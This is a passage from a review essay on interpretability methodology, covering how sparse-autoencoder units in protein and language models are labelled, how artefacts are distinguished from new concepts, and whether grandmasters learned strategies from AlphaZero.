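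In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) compared these annotations with units from sparse autoencoders. They trained the autoencoders on all six layers of a small protein model, ESM-2, expanding 320 activations per amino acid into 10,240 units. They then tested the units against 433 concepts on 25,000 proteins, using the best of five cutoffs for each unit-concept pair, and repeated the test on another 25,000 proteins. They counted a match only if F1 exceeded 0.5 both times.

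Ordinary recall was misleading for one unit, which is active on just two amino acids in each tyrosine recombinase domain and never outside one. Its precision is perfect, but the domains are hundreds of amino acids long, so its recall is 0.011 and its F1 about 0.02. Simon and Zou therefore counted a domain as found if the unit was active anywhere inside it, which raised the recall to 1. This is a sensible way to test whether a unit is specific to a kind of domain, but "tyrosine recombinase domain" is a loose name for a unit that marks only two positions in each one.

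Simon and Zou found that up to 2,548 discovered units per layer of a protein model matched a concept, compared with at most 46 of the model's own neurons. The units covered up to 143 concepts, compared with 15 for the neurons. When they shuffled the model's weights and repeated the procedure, no unit matched any of the more complex biological concepts. But hundreds of units still each matched a single type of amino acid, so such simple matches are not evidence that the model has learned anything.

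Many units shared a label with other units. Three responded to different places in or near the binding site of kinases, a large family of enzymes, so each represented only part of a concept in the database. Another three matched a particular type of barrel-shaped protein, with F1 scores of 0.998, 0.793 and 0.611. Only the highest-scoring unit was specific to that type. The other two responded to barrel shapes more generally, so the best available label was too narrow for them, even though both passed the test.

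Some apparent errors were gaps in the database. One unit marks a position in the Nudix box, a short pattern that helps certain enzymes bind metal. All but one of the proteins that strongly activated it had the Nudix annotation in Swiss-Prot, and a second database, InterPro, lists a Nudix motif for the remaining protein. Another unit revealed a missing annotation for a domain called peptidase S1, which InterPro also confirmed. A third suggested binding sites in a group of bacterial enzymes, but nobody has confirmed those. The two confirmed cases are real examples of missing labels, like the 30 missed red wings, and biologists had already named both concepts.

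*RumiFold* (2026), which trains a language model to predict protein structures, later compared units with many more labels, using 9,276 concepts on 100,000 proteins. It found labels for 13.7% of the units in one version of the model and 21.3% of the units from the protein model that supplies its input, compared with 1.1% for an untrained dictionary. Most of the labelled units detect a protein family or domain and are active on only a few amino acids in each member. These percentages are lower bounds, because the method treats a concept as absent wherever its annotation is missing.

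The databases are much less complete for some concepts than for others. To find a short functional pattern in proteins, researchers have to locate regions with the same function and align them. According to *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model*, the main database of such patterns in complex organisms contained only about 350 in 2025. If a unit matches none of them, that is therefore weak evidence that it represents something new.

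### What an unmatched unit may be

Swiss-Prot concepts labelled fewer than 20% of Simon and Zou's units in any layer. An unmatched unit may stand for a known concept that is missing from the label set, or it may be a mixture of labelled concepts or a fragment of one. It may also be an artefact of the method, the sample or the recording. The remaining possibility is something new, meaning a concept that nobody has described. Different checks separate these possibilities:

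| The unit may be | Check |
|---|---|
| A missing known concept, or a mixture or fragment | Try to predict the unit from combinations and subdivisions of the existing labels. If none works on new examples, label the missing concept directly and measure the match. |
| A missing known concept, or an artefact | Label the concept in data from a different source. The match should persist if the unit tracks the concept, and disappear if it depended on the original sample or recording. |
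| A missing known concept, or something new | Search other databases and ask specialists whether they recognise what the examples share. |
| A mixture or fragment, or an artefact | Present each labelled part separately in data from a different source, and see whether the unit still responds to it. |
| A mixture or fragment, or something new | Teach people or a classifier the grouping from some kinds of example, and test them on the others. Success suggests that the examples share more than a list of known parts. |
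| An artefact, or something new | Look for the same grouping in independently collected data and a separately trained model, then test a prediction that follows from it. |

InterPLM's missing annotations show the value of checking other databases early. Testing combinations of labels takes little compute, but it makes chance matches much more common. A set of 1,000 labels has 499,500 pairs, so testing "one label or the other" against 100,000 units at a false-positive rate of one in a million would produce about 50,000 matches by chance. A researcher would need a far stricter threshold, or a good reason to suspect a particular combination.

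When a unit matches no known label, it is often hard to tell whether its concept is new, because a failed search may only mean that nobody asked the right specialist. Adams et al. (2025), in *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, therefore treat protein units that predict an outcome but have no known function as hypotheses about unknown mechanisms. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* looks for units associated with heat resistance in nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments. Experts had to interpret these units by hand. Some corresponded to known stabilising features, such as chemical bonds between parts of the chain, while others marked amino acids that nobody had linked to stability. Replacing those amino acids and measuring the melting temperature could test whether they affect stability.

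### Automated descriptions

A language model can describe a unit for which no label exists. It receives examples that activate the unit to different degrees and writes a description of what seems to activate it. Then, using only the description and new examples, it predicts how strongly each example activates the unit. The description's score is usually the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

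Simon and Zou applied this to 1,200 units, using Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each unit, they gave the model about 40 proteins with their database entries, then had it predict the unit's highest strength in a separate set of proteins. The median correlation between predicted and actual values was 0.72. How well a unit matched a Swiss-Prot concept was only weakly correlated with how well its description worked (0.11), so descriptions can be useful for units that the labels don't cover.

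This score leaves out several things. It concerns only a unit's highest activation in each protein, so a description that names the right protein family can score well without identifying which amino acids activate the unit. Simon and Zou also excluded units that were strongly active on too few proteins, and they used test proteins that covered the whole range of activation strengths, even though most units are inactive on most proteins.

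A test set with equal numbers of proteins that do and don't activate a unit can make a loose description look precise. Suppose a description fits 90% of the proteins that activate the unit and 10% of those that don't. In this test set, 90% of the proteins that fit the description activate the unit. If only 1% of all proteins activate it, the share among all proteins that fit the description is 0.9 / (0.9 + 9.9), or about 8%. Descriptions can also score well on networks with random weights, so a high score doesn't establish that the network learned the concept.

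A describer can also produce an answer for every unit, even when no good one exists. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) reports that a team of GPT-5 agents described all 16,384 units of an autoencoder for a larger protein model, ESMC. It lists 2,984 units for binding sites, 3,096 for structural motifs, 2,254 for domains and similar counts for other familiar categories. The eleven categories it names cover 16,113 units, which leaves at most 271 that could be listed as having no known meaning, even though curated labels match only a minority of units in comparable models. The descriptions may be right where the databases are incomplete, but describing every unit is not evidence that people already know every concept.

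The problem is worse when the describer must choose from a fixed vocabulary, as when Rao and colleagues gave each unit the closest common English word. The closest word for a high-low frequency detector might be "blurry", even though it responds only when there is sharp detail next to the blur and would be inactive on a photograph that was blurred all over. No single common word would predict its activity well, so it would get a low score and look like a poor unit.

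A describer that writes sentences could combine familiar words into "fine detail on one side and coarse detail on the other". But it would have to detect the contrast first, and it might instead describe the animals or furniture that happened to be in the examples. Some concepts, like the chess strategies that grandmasters learned from examples, may have no short description. A low description score therefore has at least three possible causes: the unit has no coherent meaning, the describer missed the meaning, or existing words don't express it.

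Asking people doesn't remove this difficulty. In Rao and colleagues' user study, the units that matched their assigned word poorly also got lower ratings for consistency. Many of those units may be incoherent, but a unit for an unfamiliar concept would get the same low ratings if participants couldn't see what its images had in common. One way to tell the two apart is to show people example images and ask them to predict, without naming anything, how the unit will respond to new ones.

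### How people rate machine-written names

Guide Labs tested whether people find machine-written concept names fitting. The names come from the library of labelled concepts it used to train Steerling-8B's named units, so the study doesn't test names for discovered units. It is still useful because participants worked with lists of associated words, which researchers often have as evidence for a discovered unit.

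For each concept, the company ranked words by lift, which is a word's frequency in passages labelled with the concept divided by its frequency in all passages. A word that makes up 0.2% of the words in passages with that label and 0.001% of the words in all passages has a lift of 200. The researchers left out words too rare to give a reliable figure.

In the first phase, nine annotators saw only these lists of words, for 100 concepts from across the library. They named each list and rated from 1 to 5 how well the words formed a recognisable concept. They gave 303 responses, with a median of three annotators per concept and an average rating of 3.52. Annotators judged the concept recognisable (4 or 5) in 55% of responses, borderline (3) in 27%, and incoherent or noisy (1 or 2) in 17%. Agreement was moderate, and annotators were unanimous about whether the words were coherent for only 53% of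 the concepts.

In the second phase, eight annotators rated how well different names fitted the same lists, without knowing where the names came from. This phase covered only 34 of the 100 concepts. The options included names of related concepts, and nobody rated a name they had written.

| Name | Average fit (1–5) |
|---|---|
| Written by a language model | 3.98 |
| Written by another annotator | 3.50 |
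| Name of a different concept with a similar meaning | 2.72 |
| Name of a different concept from a nearby subject category | 2.08 |

The machine-written name got a 4 or 5 in 79% of ratings, compared with 63% for the human names. In direct comparisons, it had a 62% chance of beating a human name. Its average lead was about 0.5 points when the words were fairly or very coherent but only 0.2 when they were not. Guide Labs takes this as evidence that the language model was naming real patterns, since names that were merely fluent should have had a similar lead in both cases.

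The comparison wasn't quite equal, because the language model had named the concepts from clusters of descriptive tags, while the people writing names saw only the word lists. The sample was also small, and 160 of the 205 sets of ratings came from just 20 of the concepts. The study supports the claim that machine-written names can be at least as good as quick human ones for these concepts. But names for the wrong concept averaged 2.72 when the meanings were similar, so a plausible name can get a middling rating without being right. Such a mistake could be hard to recognise for a discovered unit, because nobody knows its true concept in advance.

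## How can a new concept be told apart from an artefact?

A discovered unit that matches no human label may be an artefact, a pattern that someone mistakes for an entity. The pattern itself is usually real. For example, when a photographer points a camera towards the sun, light reflecting inside the lens can leave a row of bright discs across the picture. These discs appear in many photographs, so a network could easily form a unit for them. Someone interpreting that unit would be wrong to take the discs for objects in the sky.

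### Where artefacts come from

Sometimes the discovery method creates the pattern. Peng and colleagues describe a dictionary of 4,096 units in which one unit responds to mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and questions about the *Transformers* robots. Someone with only that dictionary might look for a hidden theme connecting them. A dictionary of 131,072 units for the same model has separate units for the robots, the electrical devices and geometric transformations, so the combined unit probably arose because the smaller dictionary had too few units to represent them separately. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026) likewise reports that how well a sparse autoencoder separates features depends on design choices that may seem incidental.

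The sample can also contain correlations that don't exist elsewhere. Dermatologists often put a ruler next to a skin lesion that worries them. In 2018, Akhila Narla and colleagues reported that their classifier was more likely to label a lesion malignant if there was a ruler in the photograph. The rulers did predict cancer in that collection, but they are not part of the disease.

Recording equipment leaves traces in the data. John Zech and colleagues found in 2018 that a network could identify which of two hospital systems a chest X-ray came from with more than 99.9% accuracy. About 34% of the X-rays from one system showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% from the other. A network trained on both could therefore predict pneumonia fairly well just by recognising the hospital system.

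Finally, naming a unit can make it seem more coherent than it is. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders with some weights kept at or near random values, then had a language model describe the units. The descriptions included "terms related to measurements and quantities" and "words expressing kindness and positive traits of individuals", which give no indication that the units were partly random.

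More data helps only if it differs from the original data in the right way. A million more photographs from the same clinic would contain the same rulers, and retraining the same small dictionary might merge the same three kinds of transformer again.

### Searching where there is nothing to find

Researchers can test how readily a method produces artefacts by applying it to something that can't contain what the method is meant to find. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis of the time found places in the salmon's brain whose signal seemed to follow the photographs. The analysis tested many places without correcting for the number of tests.

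*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the exercise with BERT, a language model, after giving it random weights. At the usual 5% threshold, some of its activations correlated with whether a film review was positive. A probe also predicted the answer better than chance. Correcting for the number of tests should remove the correlations, but the probe's result is harder to dismiss. Random weights scramble the words of a review without erasing them, so the activations still contain information that the network didn't learn, and a probe may be able to detect that the review contained "terrible".

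Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran this kind of test on sparse autoencoders. They compared trained Pythia language models, with between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights, with three randomised versions of each. The first had the weights from before training. The second had random weights with the same average and spread as the trained ones, and the third was the same as the second but kept the trained tables that link words to activations. As a control, they also fed the trained model new random numbers in place of each word, so that a word had a different input each time it appeared.

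For each autoencoder, a language model described 100 units, then used each description to judge whether marked words in new text activated that unit. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The trained version had a clearer lead in the smallest models.

A random network can have describable units because its input already has structure. Suppose the activations for a text are *x* = *Dz*, where the columns of *D* are directions for different words and *z* is a sparse list of which words are present. Multiplying by a random table of weights *W* gives

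Wx = (WD)z.

The directions have changed, but *z* is the same and just as sparse. An autoencoder could therefore find a unit in a random network that is correctly described as "Tuesday". The unit would reflect a real property of the text, but presenting it as something the network had learned would make it an artefact. Heap and colleagues also found signs that random networks can make their inputs sparser, and they leave open which effect matters more.

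Heap and colleagues did find a difference that the description scores had missed. They used entropy to measure how widely each unit's activity was spread over different words or word pieces. The entropy rose in later layers of the trained models, as one would expect if the units were becoming more abstract, but generally stayed low in the randomised models. They therefore do not claim that autoencoders find nothing extra in trained models. They also point to earlier work on chess, where autoencoders extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained models than from random ones. That may be because a concept like a knight fork isn't already present as a sparse item in the list of moves.

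### Autoencoders that are partly random

Korznikov and colleagues left the language model alone and randomised the autoencoder. In one version, the directions stayed at their random starting values. In another, they could move, but only while their similarity to the starting value was at least 0.8. In a third, the directions were free but the encoder weights, which determine what activates each unit, stayed random. For one common design with 73,728 units, trained on Google's Gemma-2-2B, the results were:

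| Version | Variance explained | Detecting a concept with one unit | Editing one fact but not others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions near their random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Directions random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The units' descriptions were also similarly accurate. When a language model used them to predict whether a passage activated a unit, it was right 87% of the time for the partly random units and 90% for the fully trained ones, compared with 50% by chance.

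No single random version does well on everything, so the comparison is less damaging than it looks. The version that is best at editing is weaker at detection, and vice versa. Across two language models and several designs, the fully trained versions explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons, and were significantly better at detection in 21 and at editing in 20.

The version with nearly random directions can also learn a good deal. Each direction can turn about 37 degrees from its random start before their similarity falls below the limit of 0.8. If it turns that far towards a perpendicular feature, its similarity to the feature reaches 0.6, whereas two random directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The encoder in this version is also unconstrained, so it can learn to recognise the feature accurately. The version with a random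 encoder is a stricter test of what a unit responds to, and only about 30% of its units had a description score above 0.7. The scores therefore contain some evidence of learning, but a high score isn't enough to show that a particular unit has learned a concept. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of the tests rather than a verdict against sparse autoencoders.

### The features that go missing

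Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial data whose true features they knew. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each example from about 20 of them. The most common features appeared in about one example in 16, and the rarest in about one in 300,000. They trained four kinds of autoencoder on this data, each with 3,200 units and an average number of active units that matched the data. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, and the fourth, the top-k version, recovered 43%.

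The features they missed were nearly all rare. With this range of frequencies, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature activity, while the rarer half account for less than 1%. An autoencoder can miss the rarer half and still have almost as low a loss as one that represents every feature. A good reconstruction is therefore very weak evidence that the units include rare features.

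This is a serious problem for anyone looking for unnamed concepts, which are more likely to be rare. People have had many chances to notice and name something that appears in one text out of 16. The search may therefore return units for common concepts, along with some artefacts, and miss the unnamed ones.

Even when all the features were equally common, one method recovered just 3 of the 3,200, while the top-k version recovered 99.9%. The top-k version's success may not carry over to language models, since partly random variants of it again came close to the fully trained one on Gemma.

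The atomic theory of Peng and colleagues offers a more hopeful explanation, that dictionaries miss rare features because they are too small and larger ones would find them. As the theory predicts, common features were more likely than rare ones to persist in larger dictionaries. But the artificial dictionaries had a unit available for every feature and still missed most of them, so size alone may not be enough. Nobody knows how many rare features of a real language model have never appeared in any dictionary.

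Measures of quality need testing as well. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) examined six that researchers use to compare autoencoders. Scores on two of them, which measure how removing units affects probes, could get worse as an autoencoder trained for longer. One of these had an average score of 0.094 at a common setting, but repeated runs on the same autoencoder varied so much that two scores had to differ by 0.083 before the difference was reliable. The most dependable measure was a set of 113 detection tasks. Chanin could check some of the measures against artificial data with known features. This was not possible for the description score, which people use most often to decide whether a unit is meaningful, because artificial features have no meaning for a language model to describe.

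### Patterns that predict but look like noise

Some patterns in data help predict the correct label even though people can't recognise them. An adversarial example is an image with changes too small for people to notice that make a network give the wrong answer. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argued that many of these errors come from such patterns, whereas researchers had often treated them as faults of the network.

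"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" calls a feature useful if it points towards the right answer on average. With two classes labelled *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, the average of *y* × *f*(*x*) must be above zero, where *f*(*x*) is the feature's value for image *x*. A robust feature stays useful even after someone makes the most harmful change to each image that is still too small to notice. If the average is 0.3 and such changes can lower it by 0.5, to −0.2, the feature is useful but non-robust.

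To test whether such features exist, the researchers used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They changed each photograph slightly so that a trained network put it in a different class, then labelled it with that class. A picture of a dog might still look like a dog but be labelled "cat". They trained a new network on these pictures alone and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

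When they chose the wrong labels at random, the new network was right 63.3% of the time, compared with 95.3% after ordinary training and 10% for guessing. In a second version, every class had a fixed wrong label, so all the dogs might be labelled "cat". A network that learned from the visible animals would call ordinary dogs "cats" and be wrong nearly every time. The network was right 43.7% of the time, so the tiny changes must have contained something that also occurs in ordinary photographs of cats, and the network must have learned it. On a larger collection of images, the network was right 87.9% of the time with random labels and 64.4% with fixed ones.

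Gabriel Goh showed that the changes in the random version also carry a little robust information, which may explain a small part of its accuracy. The accuracy in the fixed version is harder to explain this way, because robust information there points to the wrong class.

Preetum Nakkiran constructed other adversarial examples that fool one network but don't transfer to others, and a network trained on them learned nothing useful about ordinary images. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots in one network's weights. Training a new network on the examples is therefore a good way to tell a quirk of one model from a pattern in the data.

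The test doesn't establish what the pattern is. Its photographs came from the same collection as the training photographs, so the network could have learned traces of how people gathered, shrank or compressed them. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many non-robust features may instead respond to small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. If so, the features are fragments of named concepts and look strange only because they are small and out of context.

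*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) tests whether non-robust features remain useful for other kinds of learning. Natural image features help a network whether or not it learns from labels. Non-robust features helped much less without labels, which makes them look more like shortcuts for learning with labels than general facts about the objects. This is good evidence against treating them as equal to ordinary features, although a pattern can be real and still be useful for only one purpose.

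Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, suggests that features people can't make sense of might be real but available only to an "alien" kind of perception, or might be artefacts of deep learning. Successful prediction doesn't show which they are, because artefacts also support predictions. Lens flare, for instance, reliably indicates a bright light near the edge of the picture.

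Another of Buckner's examples is the Gibbs phenomenon. If someone rebuilds a sharp edge from a limited number of smooth waves, the result overshoots by about 9% of the height of the edge and then ripples. Adding more waves makes the ripples narrower but doesn't lower the overshoot. In an MRI scan, the ripples can appear as stripes next to a boundary between tissues. A doctor could use the stripes to locate the boundary but would be wrong to take them for layers of tissue. Doctors can avoid this mistake because a theory of how the stripes arise predicts where they will appear and how they will change with the scanner's settings.

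In *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning*, Buckner argues that deep learning needs a theory of its own artefacts. A pattern's appearance isn't a good enough guide to whether it is an artefact. An early idea was that adversarial examples arose because networks were too sensitive to fine detail, so smoothing or rotating an image would remove the problem. This defeated some attacks, but researchers soon found others that survived it. Buckner's argument fits methodologists' usual worry about prediction, but no one yet has a theory of which patterns a network's own processing will produce.

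### Race in X-rays

In medical imaging, networks can predict a familiar label from an unfamiliar cue. In 2022, Judy Gichoya and colleagues reported that networks could predict patients' self-reported race from X-rays. Given one X-ray from a patient in a particular group and one from a patient outside it, the networks rated the first as more likely to belong to the group between 91% and 99% of the time. This held on images from hospitals that had supplied no training data. Radiologists could not identify what the networks were responding to.

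The researchers ruled out several obvious explanations. Predictions from body mass index alone scored only 55% on the same scale, where 50% is guessing, and predictions from the patients' diseases scored 61%. The networks also still worked after filters removed so much of the image that people could no longer recognise it as an X-ray.

Success at other hospitals makes it very unlikely that the cue is a quirk of one machine. The cue is real in that it is a stable property of X-rays from these health systems, but this does not show that it is a property of patients' bodies. William Lotter found in 2024 that technical factors, such as how a program processes the image's contrast, influence networks' predictions of race. If hospitals tend to X-ray some groups in different circumstances, for example at the bedside instead of in the X-ray department, the equipment and settings could reveal something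 about race without any difference in anatomy.

Both bodily and technical cues may contribute. Researchers could learn more by X-raying the same people on several machines at different settings, because a bodily cue should persist while a technical one should change with the equipment. A hospital that wants to prevent a diagnostic model from using race would care about either kind of cue, but a biologist studying the body would consider a cue from the machine's settings an artefact.

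### What each test rules out

No single test deals with all the sources of artefacts, but five of them cover most of the ground:

| Test | What a pass makes unlikely | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Null baseline: the unit does better than units from random networks or shuffled labels | The method finds such units in anything | The pattern comes from the sample or the equipment |
| Recurrence: separate training runs or models form the same unit | One run produced it by accident | The runs share data, or a bias in the method |
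| Intervention: changing the unit changes the output as its description predicts | The model ignores the unit | The model relies on an artefact, such as a ruler |
| Another source: the pattern appears in data that other people collected with other equipment | It is a quirk of one collection or machine | The sources share the same quirk |
| New prediction: the concept implies something nobody has checked, and it turns out to be true | Explanations that predicted something else | A rival explanation made the same prediction |

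Null baselines often take little compute. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists shuffled labels, randomly rotated activations, partly trained models and models with one block of random weights. Even 20 random versions are enough for a basic test, because a real result that beats all 20 has a *p*-value of 1/21, just under 5%. The right baseline depends on the claim. A fully random network shows what the method finds without any learning, while a partly trained one can show whether a unit existed before the model acquired some ability. The paper nevertheless calls such tests a low bar, because two incompatible explanations can both beat a random network.

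The effect of intervening on a unit has to be measured directly, because correlations predict it poorly. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, gave Gemma-2-9B the text "In Turkey, people commonly speak" and ranked units by how strongly their activity was associated with the model's answers. Setting the top unit to zero hardly changed the probability of "Turkish", while setting the 23rd unit to zero raised it from 0.349 to 0.403. They chose this example afterwards as an illustration, but the overall results agree with it. Across four pairs of models and autoencoders, predictions from the model's gradients (how the output responds to tiny changes in the activations) got the direction of the effect right in 91% to 97% of cases where there was an effect, compared with only 17% to 35% for predictions from a linear probe. One likely reason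 is that the probe uses only activity at the last word of the text, so it predicts no effect for a unit that is active only on earlier words.

A failed intervention is also hard to interpret. Networks often have several ways to reach the same answer, so if a unit is removed, another part of the network may compensate and leave the output unchanged.

The most convincing test is a new prediction that is specific enough to fail. For example, Entezari and Bair suggested that visual cortex might contain cells like the blur-contrast units in AlexNet, and other researchers later found partly similar cells in mice. This is a good example because neither the network's training images nor its architecture could have produced the cells in mice. Researchers can also test a concept from a chess program by teaching it to another player.

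### How much a passed test is worth

A test can be quite accurate and still leave mostly artefacts, if artefacts are common to begin with. Suppose that 5% of 1,000 candidate units stand for something real, and that a test passes 90% of the real ones and 20% of the artefacts. It passes 45 of the 50 real units and 190 of the 950 artefacts. The share of passing units that are real is then

45 / (45 + 190) = 19%.

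That is nearly four times the original 5%, but four out of five "discoveries" would still be artefacts.

The 5% is only an illustration, because nobody knows the true share of real units, but null baselines can give a rough estimate of the 20%. In the autoencoder with a random encoder, about 30% of units had a description score above 0.7. If 30% of artefacts passed that threshold and the other numbers stayed the same, only 14% of the passing units would be real.

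The 90% figure is just as doubtful, because a test that works well for common features may fail for rare ones. If the test passed only 20% of the real but rare units, it would pass 10 of the 50 along with the 190 artefacts, and 5% of the passing units would be real. That is the same share as before the test, so passing would provide no evidence that a unit is real.

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, tries to control the share of false discoveries directly. The method creates a random imitation of each unit that has the same correlations with the other units but no additional information about the label. It then compares how well each unit and its imitation predict the label. How often the imitation predicts better indicates how many originals would do so by luck, and the method sets its threshold accordingly. Enkhbayar tested 512 units from a small language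 model on film reviews labelled positive or negative, aiming for at most 10% false discoveries on average. The method selected 129 units, of which about 13 could be expected to be false.

"Real" in that title means "linked to this label", which is much narrower than standing for an entity. Enkhbayar concludes that the other 75% are noise or misleading correlations, but a unit that tracks dates perfectly would also fail a test for sentiment. The guarantee is only approximate, because the method models the units' activations with bell curves even though activations can't be negative. The 512 candidates were also the most active of 32,768 units, so most units that rarely activate were never tested.

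Combining tests helps a great deal if they fail for different reasons. Suppose the 45 real units and 190 artefacts that passed the first test go through a second, independent test with the same pass rates. About 41 real units and 38 artefacts remain, so 52% are real. After a third such test, about 36 real units and 8 artefacts remain, so 83% are real. By then, the tests have also rejected about 14 of the original 50 real units.

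If the tests share a weakness, most of this gain disappears. Suppose the first test checks a unit on new X-rays from the same hospital, and the second checks it on a separately trained model that also used that hospital's X-rays. A unit that responds to a trace left by the hospital's scanner would pass both. If all 190 artefacts were like this, the second test would remove none of them. It would still reject a few real units, so the share of real ones would fall from 19% to 18%.

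## Have people learned new concepts from models?

Chess offers a direct way to test whether people can learn a concept from a model, because a player who has learned one should find better moves in new positions. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues ran this test with AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. They published the work as a preprint in 2023 and as a journal article, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, in 2025.

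### Finding strategies in AlphaZero

AlphaZero combines a network, which evaluates positions and suggests moves, with a search program that uses the network to explore possible continuations. Each search produces one preferred line of play and many rejected ones. Schut and colleagues assumed that some concept explains the preference, and that the concept corresponds to a direction in the network's activations. They looked for a direction *v* such that

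v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step *t*,

where z⁺ₜ is the list of activations after *t* moves of the preferred line and z⁻ₜ is the same for a rejected line. If a plan works by preventing something, they reverse the inequality. They also compare the preferred line with rejected lines that branch off later, which makes it less likely that the direction mixes several concepts.

Many directions can meet all these conditions, so the method picks the one whose entries have the smallest sum of absolute values. Suppose a layer has three neurons, and the preferred line's activations minus the rejected line's are (2, 0, −1) after the first move and (2, −1, 0) after the second. An all-zero direction would meet the condition as written, so this example also requires the preferred line to score at least 1 higher. The smallest solution is then (0.5, 0, 0), which uses only the first neuron.

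The method doesn't require human labels, but Schut and colleagues used labelled concepts to check it. In one late layer, the directions it found correctly separated new examples 99% of the time for concepts about which pieces are on the board, 92% for strategic themes and 76% for concepts from another chess program, Stockfish. Strengthening a theme's direction in the activations could also improve AlphaZero's moves in puzzles on that theme, so the network uses at least some of these directions.

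"Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap" looked for concepts that AlphaZero had learned late in training, using positions on which two versions of the program, 75 Elo points apart, disagreed about the best move. It searched two layers in which activations from AlphaZero's own games spanned more dimensions than activations from grandmasters' games. With 17,184 positions from each source, the counts were 8,269 for AlphaZero and 7,857 for grandmasters in one layer, and 6,771 and 6,544 in the other. The input positions spanned slightly fewer dimensions for AlphaZero (728 against 730), so more varied positions don't explain the difference.

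### Filtering for useful and novel strategies

Many of the directions stood for known concepts or fitted only one position, so the first filter tested whether another program could learn from them. For each direction, the researchers collected other positions, called prototypes, that met the same conditions. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the finished program's move in fewer than 20% of the prototypes. The researchers trained it on some of the prototypes and tested it on the rest. This filter removed 97.6% of the directions.

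As a control, the same student also trained on ordinary positions from AlphaZero's games. The students that trained on prototypes improved much more. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, they reached a level that AlphaZero had needed between 10,000 and 250,000 training iterations to reach by self-play. They also seem to have improved more on ordinary positions than the controls did, so the prototypes may be good lessons in general, as well as examples of one concept.

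The second filter tested novelty. The researchers rebuilt each direction from the main directions in AlphaZero's games, did the same with the main directions in human games, and compared the errors:

novelty = error using human games − error using AlphaZero's games.

They kept a direction only if this value was positive for every number of main directions they tried. This novelty filter removed 27.1% of the directions that had passed the first filter. Of every 1,000 original directions, 24 passed the first filter and about 17 passed both.

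"Novel" has a narrow meaning here, because both sets of games pass through AlphaZero's network. A concept that players know but rarely get to use could count as novel. The directions also came from AlphaZero's games, which may make them easier to rebuild from those games.

### Teaching four grandmasters

The players were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept at each stage. They first solved the puzzles alone, then studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for the same puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. Nobody told the players which puzzles shared a concept.

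The journal article gives anonymous scores:

| Grandmaster | Before | After | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 | +6 |
| All four | 13 of 52 | 24 of 52 | +21 |

The article gives the fourth player's final score as 7 of 15, but only 7 of 16 matches both the gain it reports and the percentage in the preprint.

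Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small, because if each concept counts once, any set of whole-number score changes that fits these results has a standard error of at least 0.32. The average gain is then at most 2.7 standard errors above zero instead of seven, which is much weaker but still reasonable evidence of improvement.

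The cause of the improvement is harder to identify, because the article describes no control condition for the players. For the student programs, the control was to train some of them on ordinary positions. An equivalent control for people would show some players AlphaZero's lines from unrelated positions, then give everyone the same final test. Without that comparison, the players may simply have learned to expect complicated, counterintuitive moves. Schut and colleagues mention this possibility but argue that top players already look for such moves routinely. They assigned puzzles to the two tests at random, which prevents a systematic difference in difficulty, but with four puzzles per concept, chance can still affect the scores a great deal.

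The scores could also understate what the players learned, because in the final test they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their written comments but chose a different one, which counted as wrong. Schut and colleagues fairly describe the study as a proof of concept.

### New concepts, or familiar ones in unfamiliar positions?

The players described AlphaZero's ideas as "clever" and "something new", and one called a plan "not natural". But they explained the ideas in ordinary chess terms, and most parts of the published examples are familiar.

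One concept produced a clear improvement, from none of four puzzles to two of four. In the first puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first attacks with the bishop from another square, which provokes Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreats it to the square the grandmaster chose. Players have long known how to provoke a weakness like this, but the way White uses it several moves later is surprising. White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop because the advanced pawn has left Black's king exposed. The same sacrifice would lose if the pawn had not moved.

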